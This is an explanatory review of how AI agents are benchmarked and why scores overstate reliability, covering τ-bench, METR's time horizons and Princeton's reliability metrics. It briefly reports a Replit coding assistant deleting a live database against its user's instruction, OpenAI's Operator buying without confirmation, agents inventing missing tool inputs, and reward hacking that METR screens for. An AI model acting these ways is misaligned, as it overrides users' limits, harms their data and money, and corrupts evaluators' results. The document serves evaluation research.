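# How reliably AI agents and robots complete real tasks, and why benchmark scores overstate it

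## What counts as success when an AI agent is tested

An AI agent is an AI model that works toward a goal by taking a series of actions, such as running code, filling in web forms or moving a robot's arm. The model is usually a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots. Unlike a chatbot, which only has to produce an answer, an agent changes something, such as a file, a bank balance or the position of a cup. Companies now sell agents for programming, customer service and office work, and researchers compare them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed scoring method. Scores have risen fast, but agents that score well still fail at similar work outside the test. Researchers disagree about how large this gap is and what causes it, and part of the disagreement is about what a tester should count as success.

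A language model only produces text. Software called a harness turns that text into actions, such as a click or a database query, and returns the results to the model. The harness also gives the model tools, files and memory. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers from the AI developer Anthropic, says that a test of "an agent" is always a test of the model and harness together. A low score may therefore be caused by either.

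### One test from start to finish

*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) is a customer-service test developed at Sierra, a company that makes customer-service agents. Its scores are out of date, but its design is still a good example of how such tests work. The agent plays a service representative for an online shop or an airline. It works in a sandbox, a closed computer environment that the tester can reset and where the agent cannot affect real systems or people. The shop's database holds 500 users, 50 products and 1,000 orders. The agent can access these records only through 15 tools, seven of which can change them. It also gets a written policy with the shop's rules. A second language model, GPT-4, plays the customer, following an instruction that the agent never sees.

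In one of the 115 shop tasks, a model plays Mei Davis, a customer who wants to return a water bottle and to exchange a pet bed and an office chair for the cheapest versions. The shop's policy allows only one return or exchange per delivered order, so she has to choose. The model's instructions are to ask how much each option would save, take the one that saves more, and keep it brief, because Davis is "in debt and sad today". The agent has to identify her, look up the order, compare prices, tell her both savings, get her consent and issue the return. It may take at most 30 actions, counting both messages and tool calls. When Davis has nothing more to ask, the model playing her writes a marker that ends the conversation.

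A grader, which can be a program, another model or a person, then decides whether the agent did the task. Here it is a program that makes two checks. It compares the final state of the database with the one correct state, in which the only change is the return of the bottle with a refund to a particular credit card, and it searches the agent's messages for two numbers, 54.04 and 41.64. The agent scores 1 if both checks succeed and 0 otherwise, regardless of how the rest of the conversation went. Anthropic also separates the transcript from the outcome. An agent that writes that it has booked a flight succeeds only if the reservation exists.

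This way of grading is quick and objective, but it can pass an agent that did badly and fail one that did well. An agent that returned the bottle without asking Davis to confirm would break the shop's policy and still pass, as Yao and colleagues acknowledge. Anthropic reports that on a successor to τ-bench, the model Claude Opus 4.5 found a loophole in an airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer, and the grader failed it. For *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026), Zhou, Sun and colleagues had 451 people play the customers in 165 τ-bench tasks and then asked them how it had gone. The participants reported success in 70.6% of the conversations that the grader had failed, and failure or only partial success in 33% of those it had passed. Neither verdict is obviously right, since a customer may be happy with a refund that the rules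 forbid.

In 2024, GPT-4o, the best model that Yao and colleagues tested, finished 61.2% of the shop tasks and 35.2% of the airline tasks. They read 40 of its failures in the shop. Four came from faults in the customer's instruction. Of the other 36, more than half involved a wrong detail in a tool call or wrong information given to the customer, a quarter involved a wrong decision under the policy, and in the rest the agent did only part of what the customer had asked. Sierra, announcing a much harder successor in *Hyper-τ-bench*, calls competent customer service of this kind "table stakes now". The old tasks have needed repairs, and *J-tau* (2026), which adapts the benchmark to Japanese, reports that even the revised version contains some tasks that no agent could solve or that have no single right answer.

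### What a sandbox leaves out

A program can grade the Davis task only because the task has exactly one correct ending. To ensure this, Yao and colleagues wrote an instruction, let an agent try it, read what happened and reworded the instruction until they were certain that no ambiguity remained. They ran each shop task more than 40 times while doing this. Their careful rewording also removed much of what makes a service job difficult. Sandboxes usually remove, to varying degrees, unclear requests, missing context, other people, changing systems, irreversible actions and costs.

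*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026), a synthesis of 27 papers on agent failures, describes an experiment in which users left out a detail that a tool required. The models tended to make up a plausible value instead of asking for the real one. A benchmark with only complete requests cannot reveal this problem.

Most tests involve no other people, and τ-bench uses a model to imitate a customer. Zhou and colleagues found that the same agent, GPT-5.2, succeeded 63.6% of the time with human customers and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated ones. The simulated customers were too helpful. They tended to give their name, email address and order number in one message, where a person might only mention a return "under Sarah". They were also more polite and less likely to criticize the agent. The people in this study were paid volunteers following a script, mostly English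 speakers in the United States, so real customers could behave differently. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated customers with participants from four countries on the shop tasks. Simulation overstated success on moderately difficult tasks but understated it on the hardest ones, and changing the model that played the customer moved the agent's score by as much as nine percentage points.

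Of the difficulties that benchmarks leave out, missing context is the one designers have worked hardest to add. Most agent benchmarks give the model everything it needs at the start, according to Sierra's *τ³-Bench*, which introduces a banking test where the agent has to find the relevant rules among 698 internal documents. The best model at its release, GPT-5.2, finished about 25% of the tasks. When the testers gave it exactly the right documents, it still finished only 40%, so searching was only part of the difficulty. The top score has since doubled. Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, a ranking by an independent testing firm, has Qwen3.8 Max in first place with 51.3%. Other designers have made their tests less tidy. Rubio-Licht (2026), in *OpenClaw offers an agent reality check*, describes ShellBench, a set of 100 everyday tasks in which the agent gets a short request and a workspace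 full of emails, calendar exports, spreadsheets and receipts.

The other conditions these tests leave out are harder to add. In τ-bench the same action on the same database always has the same effect, and no colleague edits the order while the agent is working on it. Live systems time out, and their owners rename fields and change date formats. Mistakes in a sandbox can also be undone, and pass-or-fail scoring treats them all as equally serious. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) recall that a coding assistant from the company Replit deleted a live database after its user had forbidden it to, and that OpenAI's Operator agent bought something without the user's confirmation. In a sandbox the tester would have restored the data and recorded a zero, the same score as for a badly formatted answer. Scores also tend to leave out time and money.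 On the banking test, Sierra found that some models took nine times as long as others with similar accuracy.

### One success or five in a row

The plainest measure of an agent is its end-to-end success rate, the share of attempts in which it finishes the whole task correctly without human help. One attempt per task gives a shaky estimate, because language models choose their words partly at random and the same agent can pass a task on one run and fail it on the next. Testers therefore repeat each task, and they can summarise the repeats in two ways. The older measure, pass@k, is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k (read "pass hat k"), the chance that all k attempts succeed. If an agent succeeds on a task with probability p, independently each time, then

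pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k  and  pass^k = p^k.

The same agent can look reliable or unreliable depending on how repeated attempts are counted. If an agent succeeds 80% of the time and makes five independent attempts, the chance that at least one succeeds (pass@5) is 1 − 0.2^5, or 99.97%. The chance that all five succeed (pass^5) is 0.8^5, or 33%.

In practice nobody knows p. The tester runs a task n times, counts c successes, and asks what share of all possible groups of k runs consists of successes only. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things out of a, the estimates for one task are

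pass^k ≈ C(c, k) / C(n, k)  and  pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

and the tester then averages over all tasks. With eight runs and six successes there are 56 possible groups of five, of which six contain no failure, so the estimate of pass^5 is about 11%. Every group of five contains at least one success, since there were only two failures to go round, and the estimate of pass@5 is 100%.

Averaging over tasks hides how consistently an agent solves each one. An agent that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half has the same expected success rate, 50%, as an agent that has even odds on every task.

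| | Average success rate | pass@5 | pass^5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady agent | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Erratic agent | 50% | 97% | 3% |

A buyer should treat the two agents very differently. A trial shows which tasks the steady agent can do, and if new work resembles the trial, the buyer can give it those tasks and leave the rest to staff. The buyer can't divide work this way with the erratic agent, because any result it delivers is as likely to be wrong as right. Somebody has to check every result, and checking a refund may take about as long as issuing one. According to Princeton University's *HAL Reliability Evaluation*, a public ranking of agents, moderate reliability may be enough for a coding assistant whose work a person reads anyway, but even a 90% success rate is unacceptable in unsupervised customer service if the other 10% fails unpredictably.

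The erratic agent is the better choice for some jobs. If checking the result is easy and reliable, as it can be for code that has to pass a set of tests, the user can let the agent try again until it succeeds. Within five attempts the erratic agent will solve 97% of the tasks, while the steady agent will never solve more than half. But trying again does not undo the harm from a failed attempt, such as debiting a customer's account by mistake.

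Real agents fall between these extremes. GPT-4o averaged 61.2% in the τ-bench shop, with a pass^8 of about 25%. If its chance of success had been the same on every task, pass^8 would have been 2%, so it must have solved a good number of tasks nearly every time. Newer models show the same mixture at a higher level. On *E-Bench* (2026), a test of multi-step tool use in which the agent must leave a product's data in exactly the right state, the top model, Kimi-K3, averaged 73.79% over three runs, with a pass@3 of 87.62% and a pass^3 of 58.82%. The difference between the last two figures means that it sometimes succeeded and sometimes failed on about 29% of the tasks. Agents with similar averages can also differ in consistency. Princeton University's *Benchmark: GAIA*, a ranking on questions that require web browsing and work with files, includes one agent with 68.5% accuracy and a consistency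 of 0.84 and another with 62.8% and 0.60. A consistency of 1 means that each task always ends the same way, and 0 means that every task is a coin toss.

### Three readings of the scores

Researchers draw three different conclusions from these results. Some think progress on benchmarks reflects a real growth in autonomy. Their main evidence is the time horizon, which METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines as the length of task, measured in human working time, that an agent is expected to complete at a stated success rate. Rabanser and colleagues hold that reliability is separate from capability and lags behind it. By reliability they mean how consistently, robustly, predictably and safely a system does what it can do. Others attribute many failures to the set-up around the model. They can cite Sierra's finding that Claude Opus 5, asked to build customer-service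 agents, passed 23.9% of the tests when working alone, while the same class of model passed 82.2% when working with an engineer who knew the job well.

People disagree on several questions that evidence can at least partly answer. Does a passing score mean the agent did the task, or might the agent have satisfied the grader another way, which researchers call reward hacking? Do agents that succeed in a sandbox also succeed on messy work and with real users? Do small error rates add up over a long task, or do agents notice and fix their mistakes? Does success on a computer carry over to robots, where nobody can reset the world after a failed attempt?

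## The view that longer benchmark tasks show growing autonomy

The best-known evidence that agents are becoming more autonomous comes from METR, a non-profit organisation in Berkeley, California, that tests what AI systems can do and how dangerous those abilities might be. Ordinary benchmark scores are hard to compare, and they stop being informative once the best models solve nearly every task. METR therefore uses the time horizon, which is how long a task takes people when a model can complete it at a given success rate, usually 50%. The best models' time horizon rose from two seconds in 2019 to about a working week in late 2026. It measures how difficult the tasks are rather than how long the agent runs, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

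The argument that this is a gain in autonomy depends on what makes long tasks hard. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), which announced the method, observes that agents seem to have more trouble stringing actions together than with the skills or knowledge needed for any single step. A five-minute programming task and an eight-hour one may require the same knowledge of the language, but in the longer one the agent also has to plan, remember what it has tried, and notice and recover from mistakes without help. If these demands are what make long tasks hard, an agent that completes longer tasks has become better at working alone. METR excludes work that is long only because it is repetitive. It treats a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, since a thousand people could each do one. A typical long task is more like debugging a complex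 system in which each repair exposes a new fault.

The way agents fail gives this view some direct support. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), the paper that introduced the time horizon, examines 31 failed runs by GPT-4 and 32 by o1, a later OpenAI model. GPT-4 failed 12 times by repeating an action that had already failed, and o1 only twice. However, o1 gave up too early in 16 of its failures, compared with eight of GPT-4's. The samples are small, and o1's failures came on harder tasks because it had solved more of the easy ones, but the results suggest that the newer model was better at changing course after a mistake.

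### From timed tasks to a horizon

METR's original suite had 170 tasks, nearly all in software, machine learning or cybersecurity. Sixty-six were single steps that take a person up to 30 seconds, 97 were more varied tasks that take between one minute and 30 hours, and seven were machine learning research problems that take eight hours each. Every task came with written instructions and an automatic grader.

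METR pays skilled people to do the tasks as quickly as they can, with the same instructions and tools as the agents. Most of them attended one of the world's top 100 universities, and they have about five years of experience on average. For the first paper, they made more than 800 attempts, which took 2,529 hours. The length of a task is the geometric mean of the times for successful attempts, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, METR records two hours. In the two groups of longer tasks, only 286 of 558 attempts succeeded. METR had no usable timings for 21 tasks, so its researchers estimated their lengths.

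Then the agents attempt the same tasks. METR chooses a harness for each model and adjusts it on a small set of practice tasks to remove failures that have little to do with the model's ability. It runs each model six times on each task (about eight in the first paper), with limits on time and the amount of text the model may process. Language models and keyword searches flag runs that may involve reward hacking, staff look for more by hand, and several reviewers check the flagged runs and correct the scores. The process usually takes at least one to two weeks per model.

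Finally METR fits a curve to each agent's results. If t is the time a person needs for a task and h is the agent's 50% horizon, the predicted chance of success is

p = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability. When a task is as long as the horizon, the two logarithms cancel and p is 50%. Each doubling of the task's length lowers the number inside σ by β, so a large β means success drops steeply as tasks get longer. METR fits h and β to the agent's record of successes and failures. It gives less weight to each task from a large family of similar ones, so that no family dominates the result.

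The same curve gives the 80% horizon. Since σ(1.386) is 0.8, the agent has an 80% chance of success on tasks of length

t₈₀ = h × 2^(−1.386/β).

METR estimated that GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. tdo (2025) gives the 80% horizon as 25 minutes in *tdko's Shortform*, a series of short posts on the forum LessWrong. These two numbers imply a β of about 0.56, which determines the rest of the curve. The table applies the curve to five of METR's tasks.

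| Task | Human time | GPT-5's chance of success on the fitted curve |
|---|---|---|
| Pick out the shell script from four file names | 3 seconds | over 99% |
| Look up a simple fact on Wikipedia | 1 minute | 98% |
| Find and fix a fault in the input files of a molecular simulation | 9 minutes | 90% |
| Write a program that converts data between two formats, working out the rules from examples | 56 minutes | 67% |
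| Make a tool for testing trading strategies 30 times faster | 8 hours | 26% |

These percentages are averages for tasks of a given length. GPT-5 may find a particular eight-hour task easy, or a particular nine-minute task impossible.

### From seconds to a working week

Kwa and colleagues first published their results in March 2025 and later extended them to o3, another OpenAI model. GPT-2, from 2019, had a horizon of two seconds, and o3 had one of about 110 minutes. From GPT-2 to o3, the horizon doubled about every seven months (207 days, with a 95% confidence interval of 166 to 240 days). Extending this trend, the researchers projected that agents would reach tasks of one month, or 167 working hours, between mid-2028 and mid-2031.

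The first suite soon became too easy. Most of the tasks that determined the horizon took people eight hours or less, according to METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so METR needed longer ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), released in January, used a larger suite to re-estimate the horizons of 14 of the 33 models that METR had measured before. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), a reanalysis of METR's data, points out that 155 of the old suite's 170 tasks are also among the new suite's 228, so this agreement is reassuring but weaker evidence than a fresh replication would be.

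The newer results also showed faster growth. *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, put it at about tenfold a year (doubling every 3.6 months), compared with about threefold a year before 2024 (doubling every 7.6 months). The post attributed the acceleration to reinforcement learning, in which a developer trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. It predicted that growth would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once this training made up a sizeable share of spending on computing.

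Through the first half of 2026, models improved faster than METR could write difficult tasks. Episode *47* of the podcast AXRP (2026), an interview with METR's David Rein, gives Claude Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 4 hours 50 minutes. In January Ajeya Cotra, a forecaster who has since joined METR, guessed that the best horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. Opus 4.6 came out in February, two and a half months after its predecessor, with an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) already thought her forecast was much too low. She did not take the 12 hours literally, since the confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours. The suite contained only 19 software tasks longer than eight hours. Cotra reports that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably, so few tasks were left that could distinguish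 a very good agent from an even better one.

In May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The next month METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests. METR could not establish an upper limit to the model's abilities and said it would need more hard tasks to do so.

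METR published a new task suite in November. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) focus on abilities that matter for AI research and development. They added tasks that would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. This news report takes its figures from The Information. The doubling rate is the same as at the start of the year, so the slowdown that the LessWrong post expected has not yet arrived.

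If GPT-6 Astra's 50% horizon is 40 hours, two more doublings would take agents almost to the 167 hours that Kwa and colleagues counted as a month. At the present pace, they would get there around mid-2027, a year before the earliest date in that forecast. This assumes that the trend continues and that the human times for the new tasks are accurate, though Faisal notes that most of them are estimates.

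### Checking the scale

METR's formula contains an assumption that a reader of the chart can easily miss. Every doubling of human time is supposed to add the same amount of difficulty for an agent, whether the task grows from one minute to two or from four hours to eight. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, tested it. The two statisticians, from the University of California, Berkeley, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI models. In place of the straight line they used a flexible curve f, the same for all models, that can only stay level or rise as tasks get longer:

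log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β f(log₂ t),

where α is the ability of the model in question. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success, and if f were a straight line this would be METR's formula again, with one β for all models.

The curve was close to straight over most of its range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, meaning that a half-hour task is only slightly harder for agents than a two-minute one. It is therefore much easier for a model to go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold gains and look the same size on METR's chart. To check that they weren't just fitting noise, Nguyen and Fithian repeatedly set aside a fifth of the data and predicted it from the rest. Their models predicted it better than the straight line did.

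GPT-4 had a horizon of about 4 minutes, inside the flat stretch, and o3 had one well beyond it, so some of the apparent leap between them probably reflects the scale and not the models. Recent progress is harder to explain this way. The growth from GPT-5's two hours to GPT-6 Astra's working week was entirely above 30 minutes, where the relation between human time and difficulty was close to a straight line in the old suite, though that suite had few very long tasks. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential trend. The fitting does not use release dates, so the formula cannot have produced the steady growth over time by itself.

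The human times are uncertain too. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis by a pseudonymous LessWrong author, tests the effect of no longer treating them as exact. METR drops failed human attempts, although a person who failed would often have needed longer than those who succeeded. Accounting for these failures raises the estimated task times and increases the agents' horizons by 28 to 47%. People also differ in speed. If METR's contractors were all faster or slower than average by as much as individuals typically differ, every horizon would be wrong by a factor of 2.3. Opus 4.6's 12-hour horizon could then be anything from about 5 to 28 hours, before counting any other source of error.

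The doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. There is a simple reason why it should be steadier than the horizons themselves. If all the human times are too short by the same factor c, every model's true horizon is c × h, and

log₂(c × h) = log₂ c + log₂ h.

An error that multiplies every time horizon by the same factor moves every point on METR's logarithmic chart up by the same distance and leaves the slope of the line unchanged. Even a factor of 2.3 amounts to only 1.2 doublings, or a little over four months of progress at the current rate. A defender of the trend can reasonably reply that a few months' difference in when a particular horizon arrived shouldn't change anyone's view of AI.

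An error that grows with task length would be more serious, because it would change the slope of the trend line. ErnestScribbler suggests that METR may have given the harder tasks to stronger people, which the public data cannot rule out. The recorded times for long tasks would then be too short relative to the others, and the real trend would be even steeper. Estimated times could bias the result in the opposite direction. If researchers tend to overestimate how long a person would need for a week-long project that nobody has timed, they will exaggerate recent growth. Both reanalyses used the older data, so neither settles this for the November suite, where most times are estimates.

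Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises a more basic objection. He argues that AI capability has no scale on which each step represents the same amount of improvement, as each degree does on a thermometer. Without such a scale, one cannot say that AI is improving exponentially, or that one model was a bigger leap than another. He also argues that every available measure of capability may distort it, and the flat stretch found by Nguyen and Fithian is a good example of such distortion. His objection counts against statements such as "AI is twice as capable as it was four months ago". But the argument about autonomy requires only the narrower claim that agents now finish tasks that take people days, when two years ago they could not finish tasks that take an hour. The objection has less force against that claim.

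### Messy work and judgment

METR warns against reading the horizon as the amount of ordinary work an agent can take over. The people it times are new to each task, like a freelancer or a new employee. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of real changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained the code. The agents performed about as well as expected from the contractors' times, and worse than expected from the staff's. If the same ratio held elsewhere, an eight-hour task on METR's scale would take somebody who already knows the project about half an hour to an hour and a half.

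METR's tasks are also cleaner than most jobs. They are self-contained, the instructions are complete and a program can grade the result. Kwa and colleagues scored the longer tasks on 16 kinds of "messiness", such as whether the environment changes while the agent works or whether resources are limited. Among tasks of equal length, agents did worse on the messier ones. But when the researchers split the tasks into a messier and a cleaner half, performance rose at a similar rate in both, with no sign of a plateau in the messier half. This is the best reply to the complaint that METR's tasks are artificial, because if messiness lowers performance without changing how fast it improves, agents will still reach any given standard on messy work, but later.

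It is unclear how far this reply holds. Even the messier tasks came from a suite that METR built for automatic grading, so the comparison leaves out the work that is hardest to specify. METR later found that agents perform substantially worse when people judge the work as a whole. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, draws on internal records from OpenAI and Google to argue that horizons on their employees' real tasks are far shorter than METR's trend suggests.

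Progress might plausibly be slower on work that a program cannot check, because reinforcement learning is easiest where a program can tell at once whether an attempt succeeded. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, found acceleration on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to verify. It cautions that progress on other tasks may not have sped up in the same way. METR's original suite consists almost entirely of tasks that a program can check, so the horizon may have grown fast partly because such tasks are easier to train models on.

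METR designed some of the new tasks in the November update to look into this. In one, models had to devise evaluations of AI systems that METR could use in its own research. METR's staff scored the proposals and found none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review. In another, models had to score philosophical arguments, and they did worse than people. Both tasks require the kind of judgment a researcher uses to decide which idea to pursue, and neither has an answer that a program can look up.

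The weak results fit what METR had seen earlier in the year. On an open-ended research task, Mythos 5 made poor choices about which measures of success to focus on and which information mattered most. It also occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult software tasks. METR concluded that Mythos 5 probably could not automate multi-week research projects fully and reliably. In September, METR (2026) judged its successor, Mythos 5.2, a substantial step above Anthropic's earlier model Fable 5.1, but only on verifiable tasks. METR based this judgment mainly on a contest to train a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic, which was able to review and edit METR's summary.

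Those who expect the trend to extend to judgment can point to signs of improvement. Faisal reports that METR rated the evaluations designed by Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", whereas a year ago every model was "clearly below the bar". METR's bar is presumably lower than the standard for proposals researchers would use, since they found none useful. The philosophical arguments may show whether the improvement is general. METR has been collecting results on this kind of material, and when METR (2026) tested Opus 5.5 in September, one of the five tasks was a set of conceptual arguments that people had already rated.

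There are too few judgment tasks so far to calculate a doubling time. METR's Matt Putz told MIT Technology Review that such tasks are "much harder to study, and especially to quantify". Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who has criticised AI benchmarks and worked on the reliability research described earlier, welcomed the new tasks and was not surprised that models did poorly on them. The evidence for growing autonomy is thus strong for long technical tasks with a checkable result, but for work that depends on judgment it consists of a few ratings that have risen from a low level.

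### From half the time to most of the time

Even on technical tasks, an agent that succeeds half the time seems poorly suited to working unsupervised, but how poorly depends on whether it consistently fails the same tasks. METR examined GPT-5's results on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, which is close to its horizon. GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third of them, failed every time on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

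GPT-5 was therefore closer to the steady agent of the earlier table than to the erratic one. If it had even odds on each task in the unpredictable third, its average success rate would be 50%, and its chance of succeeding five times in a row on a randomly chosen task would be about 34%, compared with 3% for the erratic agent. This consistency helps a company that repeats the same tasks, but not a user with a new two-hour task, because the user cannot tell from the task's length which third it belongs to. The tasks that GPT-5 solved "every time" were also run only six times each. An agent with a 90% chance of success on a task would pass all six runs 53% of the time, so GPT-5 may still fail some of these tasks now and then.

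The 80% horizon sets a higher standard and is much shorter. In the first paper it was a fourth to a sixth of the 50% horizon, and Kwa and colleagues concluded that models that sometimes succeed at difficult tasks still cannot reliably do tasks of moderate length. GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, only slightly longer than the 20 minutes o3 and Claude 4 Opus had reached. Still, the 80% horizon had doubled every 204 days, nearly the same rate as the 50% horizon, which had doubled every 207 days. METR regards this as evidence that reliability is rising along with capability, and it expects horizons at even higher success rates to follow a similar trend.

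In a LessWrong discussion of the tenfold growth rate, one commenter considered the idea that "today's 50% task is tomorrow's 80% task", but objected that the two horizons have historically moved together. The two statements are compatible. If the 80% horizon is always a fifth of the 50% horizon, it has to double 2.3 times to reach today's 50% horizon. That would have taken about 16 months at the pace of the first paper, and it takes about eight months if the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. On this view, reliability lags behind capability by a fixed and fairly short time.

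In the formula, the ratio between the two horizons depends only on β, so β has to be the same for successive models if the delay is to stay fixed. Nguyen and Fithian's results give some support to a constant β. A version of METR's formula with a single β for all models predicted unseen results better on 11 of 12 measures than a version with a separate β for each. On their flexible curve, however, the 80% horizons of 2025, at 20 to 25 minutes, lay in the flat stretch, where a small gain in ability lengthens the horizon a lot. Growth in the 80% horizon through that range is therefore a poor guide to how fast it will grow beyond it.

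METR does not publish a 99% horizon because estimating one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty ones could spoil the result. Unsupervised work often requires success rates above 80%, so the claim that horizons at those rates are growing at a similar pace is an extrapolation from the 50% and 80% trends.

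## The view that reliability is a separate property and lags behind

METR treats reliability as a higher threshold on the same scale, which agents reach somewhat later. Rabanser and colleagues, computer scientists at Princeton University, object that a success rate leaves out much of what a company needs to know before it lets an agent work alone. The rate does not show whether an agent fails the same tasks every time, whether the result changes when a customer words a request differently, or how much harm a failure will do.

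The group published its study in February 2026. Later that year it published a final version, with newer models and a corrected formula, at the machine learning conference ICML. The main finding is that two years of rapid gains in accuracy brought only small improvements in reliability. In *New Paper*, a summary for general readers, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan add that the AI industry has no good tools for measuring reliability, or even a good definition of it.

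### What older industries measure

Regulators do not certify an aircraft on its average performance. Rabanser and colleagues found that aviation, nuclear power, and the car, rail and process industries share four concerns about reliability. The first is consistency, which means that a system does the same thing under the same conditions, as flight-critical software must. The second is robustness, which means that it still works when conditions change, as aviation sensors must in extreme temperatures and turbulence. The third is predictability, or whether anyone can tell when the system is likely to fail, and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission models thousands of ways in which a reactor could do so. The fourth is safety, which concerns how bad the failures are. Aviation engineers aim for at most one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but accept that minor faults will be more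 common.

Engineers define reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. Calculating it requires knowing what counts as a failure, what demands the system will face and what conditions it will work in. Rabanser and colleagues argue that none of these is settled for AI agents, because an agent can reach the right result in an unsafe way, it may come across any web page or instruction, and its tools and data keep changing. They offer their metrics as a working substitute for that probability, and point out that software engineers also counted defects for years before they had a theory of software reliability.

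In *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) agree that average benchmark accuracy measures capability, not reliability, but they think established reliability engineering methods can already be adapted to AI. They want a written definition of failure and of operating conditions for each deployed system. They also want operators to record exposure, such as hours worked or tool calls made, because failure rates can't be calculated from incident counts alone. They count a correct answer after invalid reasoning as a failure, and consider an agent reliable when it notices a gap in its evidence and refers the case to a person. They think evidence about one set-up may no longer be valid once someone changes the model, the prompt or a tool, which limits what a buyer can learn from any public ranking.

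### Twelve metrics

All of the Princeton metrics run from 0 to 1, with 1 the best score. For consistency of outcomes, the tester runs each of T tasks several times and notes p̂, the share of runs that succeed. The score is

C_out = (1/T) Σ (2p̂ − 1)²,

where the sum runs over the tasks. Four successes in five runs of a task give 0.36. An agent that fails every task gets a perfect 1, which is how the group keeps this metric apart from accuracy.

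Two more metrics compare the agent's actions in each pair of runs. One measures only how often each type of action occurs. The other also accounts for order, by counting the edits needed to turn one sequence into the other. Suppose an agent looks up an order, checks the policy and issues a refund, but swaps the first two steps on the next run. The mix of actions is identical, so the first metric gives 1. Turning one three-action sequence into the other takes two edits, so the second gives 1 − 2/3, or 0.33. A customer would not care about the difference, but an auditor might. The last consistency metric covers the use of resources such as time and computing. It is e^(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation divided by the mean, so a standard deviation that is 25% of the mean gives a score of 0.78.

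Robustness compares accuracy under changed conditions with normal accuracy:

R = min(Acc_changed / Acc_normal, 1).

The group calculates it separately for technical faults, for changes in the format of data and tools, and for reworded instructions.

To measure predictability, the tester asks the agent after each task how confident it is, from 0 to 100, that it succeeded. This can help a user decide which results to check, but it comes too late to help with the decision to hand over the task. Calibration is the match between stated confidence and actual success. The tester sorts the N attempts into groups with similar confidence and calculates

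P_cal = 1 − Σ (n/N) |ȳ − c̄|,

where n is the number of attempts in a group, ȳ the share that succeeded and c̄ their average confidence. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties usually counting half. The Brier score combines the two. If c is the confidence in an attempt and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure,

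P_brier = 1 − (1/N) Σ (c − y)².

An agent can have good calibration and no discrimination at all. Suppose three agents each handle ten refunds and get seven right.

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% every time | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.79 |
| 95% for the seven successes, 30% for the three failures | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 100% every time | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.70 |

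The agent that always answers 70% is perfectly calibrated, but its answers don't help a manager with time to check only three refunds decide which ones to check. With the agent that answers 95% or 30%, the manager would catch every mistake by checking the three least confident cases, even though the agent's percentages are somewhat off. For the agent that always answers 100%, the calibration and Brier scores both equal its accuracy, so both would improve if it made fewer mistakes, even if it got no better at recognising them.

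Safety has two metrics. Compliance is the share of runs in which the agent breaks no rule. The severity metric covers only runs with a violation. The worst violation in each run is weighted 0.25 (low), 0.5 (medium) or 1 (high), and the score is 1 minus the average weight. A language model, GPT-4o, judges violations and their severity from the transcripts. It can catch broken rules that τ-bench's own grader misses, such as changing a booking without verifying the customer's identity.

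The overall reliability score is the unweighted average of consistency, robustness and predictability, with predictability measured by the Brier score. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out because an average could hide a rare disaster among many harmless runs.

### Fifteen models, two benchmarks

The final study covers 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026. One of its two benchmarks, GAIA, has 165 questions at three levels of difficulty, and people typically get over 90% right. The other is the airline part of τ-bench, but the group used only 26 of its 50 tasks because earlier researchers had found errors in the rest. According to Princeton University, the expected answer in some of the discarded tasks was to cancel a flight that the airline's policy did not allow the agent to cancel.

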